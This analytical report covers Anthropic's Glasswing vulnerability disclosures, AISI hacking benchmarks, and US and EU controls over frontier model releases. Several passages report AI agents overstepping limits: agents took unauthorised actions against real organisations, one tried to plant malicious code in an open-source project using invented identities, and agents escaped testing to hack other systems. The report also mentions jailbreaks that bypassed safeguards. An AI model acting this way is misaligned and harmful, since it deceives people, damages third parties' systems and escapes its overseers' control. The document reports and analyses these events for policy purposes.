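Finding flaws doesn't protect anyone until somebody acts on them. For open-source software, Anthropic usually sends a candidate flaw to one of the security firms, which reproduces it and writes a report for the project's maintainers. The maintainers then have to write and publish a fix, and users have to install it.

Anthropic (2026) is a public dashboard that counts how many flaws have reached each stage. The May figures for reports and patches come from a copy of the dashboard in Coopersmith (2026), *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*. The September figure for reports is an estimate based on Garrity's count of the individual findings in a separate Anthropic ledger.

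| Open-source flaws | 22 May | Early September | 2 November |
|---|---|---|---|
| Candidates | 23,019 | 26,153 | 37,966 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | About 2,550 | 5,087 |
| Patched | 97 | 421 | 629 |
| Patched, as a share of those reported | 6% | 17% | 12% |

Human checking slows the first stage. By November the firms had reviewed 6,376 candidates and confirmed 6,009, but only 1,862 of these had reached maintainers. Anthropic had sent another 3,225 reports directly, without the independent check, in some cases at the maintainers' request.

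The second stage is slow because many maintainers are volunteers with other work to do. They took two weeks on average to patch a serious flaw, and some asked Anthropic to slow down. In May, Anthropic also pointed out that most reports were still within the 90 days that the industry usually allows before details become public. Those 90 days have since passed for the early reports. Even if all 629 fixes had been for the 1,596 flaws reported by 22 May, about 61% of those flaws would still have had no known fix in November.

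Between those dates maintainers fixed 532 flaws, or about three a day. At that pace they would need almost four years to clear the remaining 4,458 reports. The real backlog is smaller, because some reports are duplicates or describe flaws that maintainers don't intend to fix, and Anthropic can miss unannounced fixes.

VulnCheck gives a much lower number of repairs, 217, as does *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026). KIberblick found that VulnCheck counted the findings that Anthropic's ledger marks as fixed, whereas the 629 includes every flaw for which maintainers have released a fix, whether or not they replied to Anthropic. The higher figure is the better measure of repair because a fix works equally well without a reply. Neither figure shows how many users have installed the fixes, as Anthropic acknowledges.

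VulnCheck's count of duplicates is more worrying, because if honest researchers can find the same flaws as Anthropic, attackers can too. The ledger had two duplicates in September and more than 1,600 in November. Garrity had warned that the longer Anthropic held findings back, the more often somebody else would find the same flaws first.

Large companies don't depend on volunteers, and their repairs probably went faster. Palo Alto Networks put over five times as many patches as usual into one release, and Oracle said it was finding and fixing flaws several times faster than before. But Anthropic hasn't published how many of the partners' 129,000 flaws have been fixed. That number would be more informative about Glasswing than all the open-source figures, which cover only a small part of the programme.

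### How long did the lead last?

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) gave Anthropic's model and its rivals the same tests. In one, "The Last Ones", a model must complete a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, which AISI estimates would take a human expert 20 hours. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that Mythos Preview was the first model to finish it. *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (Shah, 2026) gives the May result for a newer version.

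| Model | Tested or released | Attempts that finished | Average steps, out of 32 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | April 2026 | 3 of 10 | 22 |
| Mythos Preview, newer version | May 2026 | 6 of 10 | – |
| GLM-5.2 (open-weight) | June 2026 | – | 11 |
| Kimi K3 (weights promised for late July) | July 2026 | 1 of 10 | 17 |
| Most capable US models | By July 2026 | 6 or 7 of 10 | 28.5 |

OpenAI was close behind from the start. AISI saw some of its largest jumps in hacking ability in April, from Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5. The newer Mythos Preview outperformed GPT-5.5 in May, but by July OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had the best result on "The Last Ones", ahead of Mythos 5, according to The Decoder's *Open weight models now match frontier cyber performance*. Anthropic's lead over OpenAI therefore lasted about three months at most. It is less clear when Google caught up, because the evaluators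 didn't name the four publicly released closed models that had finished the test by August.

Defenders keep their lead until attackers can freely use a comparable model, most likely one they can download. A rival company can build such a model without ending that lead, as long as it also keeps attackers from using it. OpenAI hosts its models and blocks dangerous requests, although the evaluators turned such safeguards off for their tests.

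AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* calls the gap between closed and downloadable models "preparation time". That gap was 6 to 10 months in 2025. GLM-5.2, a downloadable model released in June 2026, matched a four-month-old closed model on short hacking tasks and a nearly seven-month-old one on simulated networks. If the same delay applied to Mythos Preview, attackers would have gained access to an equally capable downloadable model between early August and early November. AISI warned against assuming this, because Mythos Preview was such a large jump in capability.

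The results for Kimi K3, which appeared just over three months after Mythos Preview, suggest that open models were catching up unevenly. In *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint study by UK AISI and its American counterpart, the model finished the simulated attack once, and its safeguards didn't stop it from trying. However, the simulated network was an easy target, with no defenders watching it. When the evaluators asked Kimi K3 to exploit flaws in the engine that runs web code in Google's Chrome browser, it never gained full control in 41 tasks, while the best closed models did so in 20 on average.

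Attackers may not need an equally capable model if they can afford many attempts with a weaker one. A full run with Opus 4.6 cost AISI about $85, while AISI estimated the cost with the Chinese open-weight model DeepSeek V4-Pro at $1.19, so an attacker could make about 70 attempts for the same money. Repeated attempts help only with steps the cheaper model can sometimes complete.

Anthropic forecast in June that many other companies would have models like Mythos within 6 to 12 months, which means December 2026 at the earliest. AISI's range is shorter. By early September, about a month into AISI's range, open-source maintainers had fixed 421 of the flaws Anthropic had found. If the shorter estimates are right, attackers with a comparable model would have found most of the reported open-source flaws unfixed.

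Defenders' head start also begins again with each new model. AISI estimated in November 2025 that hacking ability was doubling every eight months, then revised this to 4.7 months, and both of April's leading models exceeded even that pace, according to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack simulations*. Mythos 5.2 can presumably find flaws that Mythos Preview missed, so defenders get another head start, but also more flaws to fix before they have finished the last batch.

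### Leaks and accidents

About 200 organisations were in the programme by June, and a thief could have reached Mythos by taking over one employee's account at any of them. Anthropic made new members meet security requirements before giving them access. Its May and June updates count flaws and patches, but not stolen logins or misuse by partners, so they can't show that access stayed with the people Anthropic had approved. By September Anthropic had seen no attempts to distil Mythos, but distillation is only one way to lose control of a model's abilities.

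Restricted access has led to harm even without theft. AISI had legitimate access to Mythos 5 for the test in which the model acted against real people and organisations. AISI attributed 17 of the 19 unauthorised actions to Mythos 5 and the other two to GPT-5.6 Sol. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into an open-source project and invented online identities to win approval for it. Vetting the customer did nothing to prevent this because it was the agent that misbehaved.

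Attackers can also learn from published fixes. Paganini (2026), in *Anthropic Mythos Found A Bug in Rejetto HFS*, reported in October that attackers were exploiting a critical flaw that Anthropic's Mythos model had found in a file-sharing program. They didn't need Mythos if they could read the public notice. Users who are slow to install updates are in the most danger, and the head start can leave them worse off for a while.

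### Was "too dangerous to release" a sales pitch?

In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, the security specialist Bruce Schneier called Glasswing "a fantastic PR move" and denied that Mythos finds flaws better than other models. He also objected that Anthropic withheld the details and expected people to trust it. Garrity wondered whether the project was an overhyped marketing campaign.

The warning could be true even though the announcement was good publicity and came about two months before Anthropic reportedly filed for its IPO. Willison accepted that calling a model too dangerous to release creates buzz, but he thought the caution was justified, partly because maintainers who had nothing to gain from Anthropic's marketing were already receiving many good AI-written reports. AISI's tests also show that in April, Mythos Preview was ahead at carrying out attacks. But Schneier's claim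 was about *finding* flaws, and it is harder to dismiss there because evidence such as Mozilla's tenfold increase compares Mythos only with Anthropic's own earlier model.

Anthropic says it keeps unrepaired flaws secret because publishing them would help attackers. In the meantime, it publishes a hash, a code calculated from the text that reveals nothing about it, for each finding it has reported or plans to report. By November, it had published hashes for about a fifth of the candidates. When Anthropic later releases the details of a finding, anyone can recalculate the hash and confirm that the company hasn't changed them. This proves that Anthropic had written the finding down when it published the hash, but not that the flaw was serious or even real.

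Anthropic may also have admitted only 50 organisations partly because computing power was scarce. Mythos Preview cost more than twice as much to use as the model Anthropic sold in June, which suggests that it was expensive to run, and later in the year demand for Anthropic's models exceeded the computing power it had planned for. Scarcity might explain part of the delay, but it doesn't explain why Anthropic kept blocking hacking requests once it had enough computing power to sell Fable to everyone. If a shortage had been the main reason, a waiting list or a higher price would have worked just as well as choosing customers by what they defend.

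There is less evidence that Anthropic restricted the model to charge more. It did set a high price for use beyond the free credits, $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens. But the credits came first, and two months later it cut the price by 60% and charged the public and approved defenders the same. Even if partners had paid for all $100 million of credits, that would have been less than 1% of Anthropic's revenue from April to June. Selling the model to everyone in April would almost certainly have earned more.

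## What happens when a government decides who may use a model?

Anthropic chose the first members of Project Glasswing itself. By the end of June 2026, US officials had forced the company to take two models off the market and were deciding which customers could try OpenAI's newest model.

### The June executive order

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June. *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (Lennett, 2026) reports that he had abruptly postponed a nearly identical draft in late May. The final text, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, gave federal agencies 60 days to develop a classified test of how good AI models are at hacking. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) uses the results to decide which models count as "covered frontier models".

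The agencies also had to design a voluntary framework that lets developers ask whether an unfinished model is covered, give the government access to it for up to 30 days, and work with officials to choose "trusted partners" that will get the model early. Trump also told officials to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get access to such models where appropriate.

Under the order, the 30 days come before the company gives the model to other trusted partners, so the public may wait longer than news reports suggest when they describe the period simply as a review before public release, as they often do. The threshold concerns only hacking, so the order would not cover a model that could help someone make a pathogen but was mediocre at breaking into computers.

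The 30 days needn't delay a launch, since officials can test a model while the company is still testing it. Trump also wrote that nothing in that section authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". Just Security argues that he couldn't lawfully have created such a requirement without a basis in existing law or a new act of Congress.

### The order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5

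Ten days later, on 12 June, the Commerce Department used a different power. Its letter to Anthropic led the company to withdraw Fable 5 and Mythos 5 from everyone. The ban on foreign nationals covered even Anthropic's own foreign employees.

The Commerce Department had sent an "is informed" letter, which notifies one company that it now needs a licence for a particular export. Heal Security's *U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5* identifies the legal basis as a 2018 law on "emerging and foundational technologies" and a section of the export regulations. Giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States can count as a "deemed export", so export controls could apply to a foreign engineer in San Francisco. According to Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, this was the first known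 use of export controls against a particular frontier model.

It is unclear whether the law reaches this far. An essay in the Harvard Law Review examines whether an AI company has "exported" anything when someone abroad sends a prompt and gets a reply. The model's weights stay on the company's servers, and only the reply leaves the country. Anthropic complied with the letter, and the question was not resolved.

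Anthropic said the letter gave no details of the security concern, and that officials had provided only verbal evidence of a way round Fable's safeguards. It argued in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that requiring every developer to recall a model over such a narrow bypass "would essentially halt all new model deployments". The company still wants officials to be able to block unsafe releases, but through a process set out in law.

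Alex Stamos, a former head of security at Facebook, reviewed an analysis of the Amazon research behind the order and found no risk beyond those other public models already posed. The Journal's *OpenAI limits its latest ChatGPT product to Trump-approved customers during cybersecurity review* quotes him as saying that "pretty much nobody in the cybersecurity industry" believed the order had a factual basis. Commerce under-secretary Kessler defended the order, telling S&P Global that the department had relied on its own evaluation of the risks, not on a phone call. He added that these letters don't need formal approval from the State, Defense and Energy departments, which review ordinary licence applications.

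The government may have had evidence it couldn't share, and Anthropic itself expects somebody to find a universal jailbreak eventually. But officials published nothing that would let outsiders weigh the risk against the harm of a worldwide shutdown. A procedure that lets one department act within hours is useful in an emergency, but it also excludes the officials most likely to question whether an emergency exists.

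Mythos 5, the less restricted model, came back first. On 26 June the department cleared it for "certain trusted partners", according to Fortune (2026). The Business Times' *US allows Anthropic to release Mythos AI to 'trusted' US organizations* (2026) reported that there were more than 100 of them. This order makes sense if officials mainly feared that unvetted users would get past Fable's safeguards, because Mythos customers had already been vetted.

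The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5, clearing the model's return* reports that the department dropped the licence requirement on 30 June in exchange for security commitments. Customers began to regain access the next day. According to the Miami Herald, the government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation had tested and approved the new safeguards before the controls were lifted. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Fable 5 is back worldwide after a two-week government ban* reports that Anthropic also set up a team to watch for reported jailbreaks around the clock and promised its government partners pre-release access. The executive order still allowed companies to decline to show their models to officials, but Anthropic agreed to show its models while getting its product back on sale.

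### The limited release of GPT-5.6

OpenAI had been showing GPT-5.6 to the government for about a month when two White House offices asked it to limit the launch. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* calls this the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before release. A source told Axios that the reason was the model's "Mythos-like" capability. Sam Altman had discussed the model with Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick two days before the launch.

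On 26 June, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to about 20 organisations. Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026) reports that the company had expected to stagger the release, but not to need government approval for each customer. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* describes the arrangement more mildly, saying only that the company had told the government which partners were taking part.

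OpenAI's strong safeguards did not prevent the limit. The company had used the equivalent of more than 700,000 hours on an A100, a type of AI chip, to search automatically for universal jailbreaks, and had concluded that the model was below its Critical threshold for hacking. OpenAI accepted the limited launch as the quickest way to a wide one, but objected to making limited launches the default because they would keep the best tools from defenders as well as ordinary customers. The administration cleared a broad launch on 8 July, 12 days after the preview began.

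### What the delays cost

There is no public figure for what either company lost, but the assumption used earlier for a week's delay, that a new model raises revenue by 5%, allows a rough estimate. Anthropic took in about $0.9 billion a week between April and June, so 19 days without Fable would have cost it about $120 million in sales. Twelve days would have cost OpenAI about $65 million, less whatever the first 20 customers spent.

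Both sums are small for companies of this size, but the damage to customers' trust could be larger. Greenberg Traurig advised businesses to list every piece of software that might call a restricted model, check which foreign employees could access it, and plan what to use instead. Those steps are also most of the work needed to switch to a competitor.

Foreign customers have more reason to worry, because an American decision can cut them off overnight. RUSI expects this to strengthen demand for home-grown models and for downloadable Chinese ones. Singapore's national AI programme, for example, already builds on Alibaba's Qwen. Risk consultancy RANE's *From Laissez Faire to Licensing* (2026) warned that the restrictions could slow American companies and help their Chinese rivals sell abroad. Governments were looking for alternatives before June, so it is hard to say how many sales American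 companies will lose because of the order.

### Is it a licence?

The liberal Center for American Progress and the right-leaning Foundation for American Innovation both think the United States now licenses frontier models in practice. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) treats the two June cases as confirming an earlier prediction that the voluntary scheme would become involuntary. The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that no single step created a licence, but that OpenAI could hardly refuse a request two weeks after seeing what happened to Anthropic.

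OpenAI called its own case voluntary, and Fortune (2026) contrasts this with Anthropic's position. Anthropic was legally required to have a licence for 18 days, while OpenAI could have launched without breaking any known rule. But a company that expects an order if it refuses a request doesn't have much choice.

The Center sees the export controls as a stark contradiction of the executive order, but they contradict its spirit more than its wording. Trump denied only that "this section" of the order authorised a licence, and the Commerce Department relied on other laws. His denial is less reassuring as a result, because the government can impose a licence without changing the order.

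Even without threats, the framework is hard to stay out of. hightechir's *#163 A Voluntary Licensing Framework for Frontier AI* points out that the threshold is secret, so a developer can find out whether its model is covered only by talking to the government. Officials also help choose who gets early access, which gives companies a commercial reason to take part. The article also considers the possibility that companies will ignore a scheme nobody enforces, but the events of June make that less likely.

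A conventional licence would have published conditions, but the administration had not released its framework by 10 September, despite finishing it in August (CBS News, *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*). Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, wrote in October that outsiders still didn't know which models the framework covered, who had read it, or whether it stopped companies from sharing models with foreign governments. Such a restriction might help explain why Britain's AI Security Institute lost early access to new American models, though nobody has shown a connection. In early November the White House refused to give key documents to a non-profit that had sued for them, despite an agreement in September (The Information, *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*).

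### When the government wants fewer limits

Anthropic, not the Pentagon, insisted on restrictions in their dispute. The company had signed a $200 million contract in July 2025, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon's supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026). Its terms for national security customers were looser than its usual ones but still prohibited "lethal autonomous warfare" and "mass surveillance of Americans".

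Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) takes its timeline from the court's opinion. In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told his department to put "any lawful use" into its AI contracts. On 24 February he gave Anthropic three days to accept such a term, and Anthropic refused two days later. On 3 March he formally declared Claude a significant supply-chain risk, and on 6 March the department ordered Claude's removal within 180 days.

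The Pentagon has a reasonable case for wanting the term. Elected governments are supposed to decide what their armed forces may do, and a supplier's private rules could interfere with an operation already under way. Anthropic can reply that the Pentagon was free to buy from another company, and OpenAI signed its own agreement for classified work around the same time. The designation goes further than ending a contract, because it also bars defence contractors from using Claude in their Pentagon work.

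Anthropic sued in two courts because the Pentagon had used two legal powers. In August a federal judge in California ruled that the Pentagon had illegally punished the company for criticising its views on AI. On 25 September the appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation 2–1. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the Pentagon reasonably feared Anthropic "might manipulate Claude's design to prevent it from performing national-security functions" (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*).

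Restricted access depends on the developer's control over a hosted model, and Katsas treated that kind of control as a danger to the customer. The danger is real, because a company could use the same control to block the military as well as hackers. If courts widely accept his argument, a company that keeps firm control of its models may become a less acceptable supplier to the government.

On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. In its petition, quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026), the company warned of "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, even without evidence of hostility or bad motive. It also argued that Hegseth had not given it the notice and chance to respond that Congress required. The petition was still pending on 20 November, when Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive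 Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, predicted that the court would probably agree to rehear the case. Morse cited three major cases since 2018 in which the court reversed rulings that had favoured the executive.

### The European Union's powers

The European Union has a published law for similar decisions, the AI Act, and the European Commission has been able to enforce its rules on general-purpose models since 2 August 2026. The Commission's AI Office can demand documents, evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. The Commission can also restrict a model's sale in the EU and fine its provider, according to The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%* (August 2026).

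| | US executive order | US export-control letter | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Must a company comply? | No | Yes | Yes |
| Models covered | Those above a classified hacking threshold | Any the Commerce Department names | General-purpose models sold in the EU, with extra duties for the most capable |
| Public criteria | No | The legal powers, but not the reasons for using them | Yes |
| When officials can act | Before release | At any time | After release; disputed before it |
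| Formal penalty | None | Penalties under export law | Up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

The largest possible fine, 3% of annual revenue, would be about $2 billion for Anthropic at its third-quarter rate of $68 billion a year. A week's delay costs the company perhaps $65 million in sales, so the fine would equal the sales lost in about seven months of delay. That is enough to matter if the company thinks a fine is likely. RUSI notes that companies hesitate to give the AI Office access because it is a regulator, so giving it stronger powers may reduce voluntary cooperation.

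The Commission's first big challenge concerns the agents from OpenAI and Anthropic that escaped during testing and hacked other systems. By mid-October the Commission had reportedly asked both companies how they contain and test their models (The Next Web, *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports*, October 2026). Some lawyers think the law's research exemption covers such tests. On 4 December Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported that the Commission planned to open formal investigations as early as that month.

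The disagreement comes from the Act's text. It excludes research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, but not testing "in real world conditions". A company can argue that it ran a simulation and that the escape was an accident. The Commission can answer that conditions became real once the agent attacked somebody's actual servers. It can also point out that the Act requires providers of the most capable models to reduce risks from development as well as from sale and use.

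If the companies win this argument, the law will apply to a dangerous model only after they start selling it, even though some of the worst incidents of 2026 happened during testing. The Commission will have trouble enforcing its decision even if it wins, because its power to keep a model off the European market is a weak threat against a company that uses the model only inside a laboratory in California.

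### Does government control make companies less hurried?

The race models suggest that a company loses less by waiting if its rivals have to wait too. A rule that made every company show its models to the government for the same 30 days would therefore remove much of the pressure to launch early, though companies would still compete to finish training first.

Such a rule wouldn't bind Chinese developers unless they sold in the country concerned. But in June, downloadable models were only roughly four to seven months behind the best closed ones at hacking. A 30-day wait would use up between a seventh and a quarter of that lead, though researchers could keep working on the next model because a review delays only sales. The warning that any restriction would let China win is therefore too strong for a short, predictable review. It is much more persuasive for a shutdown that could last three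 weeks or three months.

The American interventions haven't been predictable. Axios' *AI+ Government* calls them a "shadow AI policy", made case by case without clear rules. Suppose a company finds a weakness in its model's safeguards and expects that a forced withdrawal would cost it $175 million. If telling the government raises the chance of a withdrawal from 5% to 25%, reporting the weakness adds $35 million to the company's expected loss. A published rule that the company could keep selling the model if it fixed the weakness within a week would remove nearly all of that added loss.

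Public warnings carry a similar risk. David Sacks, who co-leads Trump's council of science and technology advisers, complained on a podcast that Anthropic's Dario Amodei had come to Washington and basically said "he had created a cyber weapon called Mythos". Sacks admitted there was some truth in the warning but blamed Amodei for alarming everyone. Another chief executive might conclude it is safer to describe a dangerous model as an ordinary improvement.

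Privately previewing GPT-5.6 to the government for a month may have helped OpenAI get a limited launch instead of a recall. But Anthropic had also worked with the government to test Fable's safeguards in the weeks before launch, so cooperation didn't reliably protect a company. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* includes the suspicion that the administration was continuing its feud with Anthropic over military use. Officials also restricted GPT-5.6, even though OpenAI had better relations with the White House, which is evidence against this suspicion. The difference in treatment could equally reflect the Amazon report, politics or Fable already being on sale.

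Political access is valuable whatever the motive was. Altman could discuss his model with the Commerce Secretary in the week it launched, which a start-up's founder probably couldn't have done. Stan (2026) argues in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that secret rules favour the large companies that have read them, and reports that the administration largely left open-source developers out of its preview of the framework. That omission is also odd on safety grounds, because nobody can recall downloadable weights, so officials can act only before release.

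The Center for American Progress wants Congress to let the president restrict a model temporarily, with mandatory disclosure, court review and possibly a congressional override. A fixed deadline would also help. If a company could sell its model unless officials gave a written reason for blocking it within 30 days, careful companies could schedule launches around the review and officials would have less room to favour a friend.
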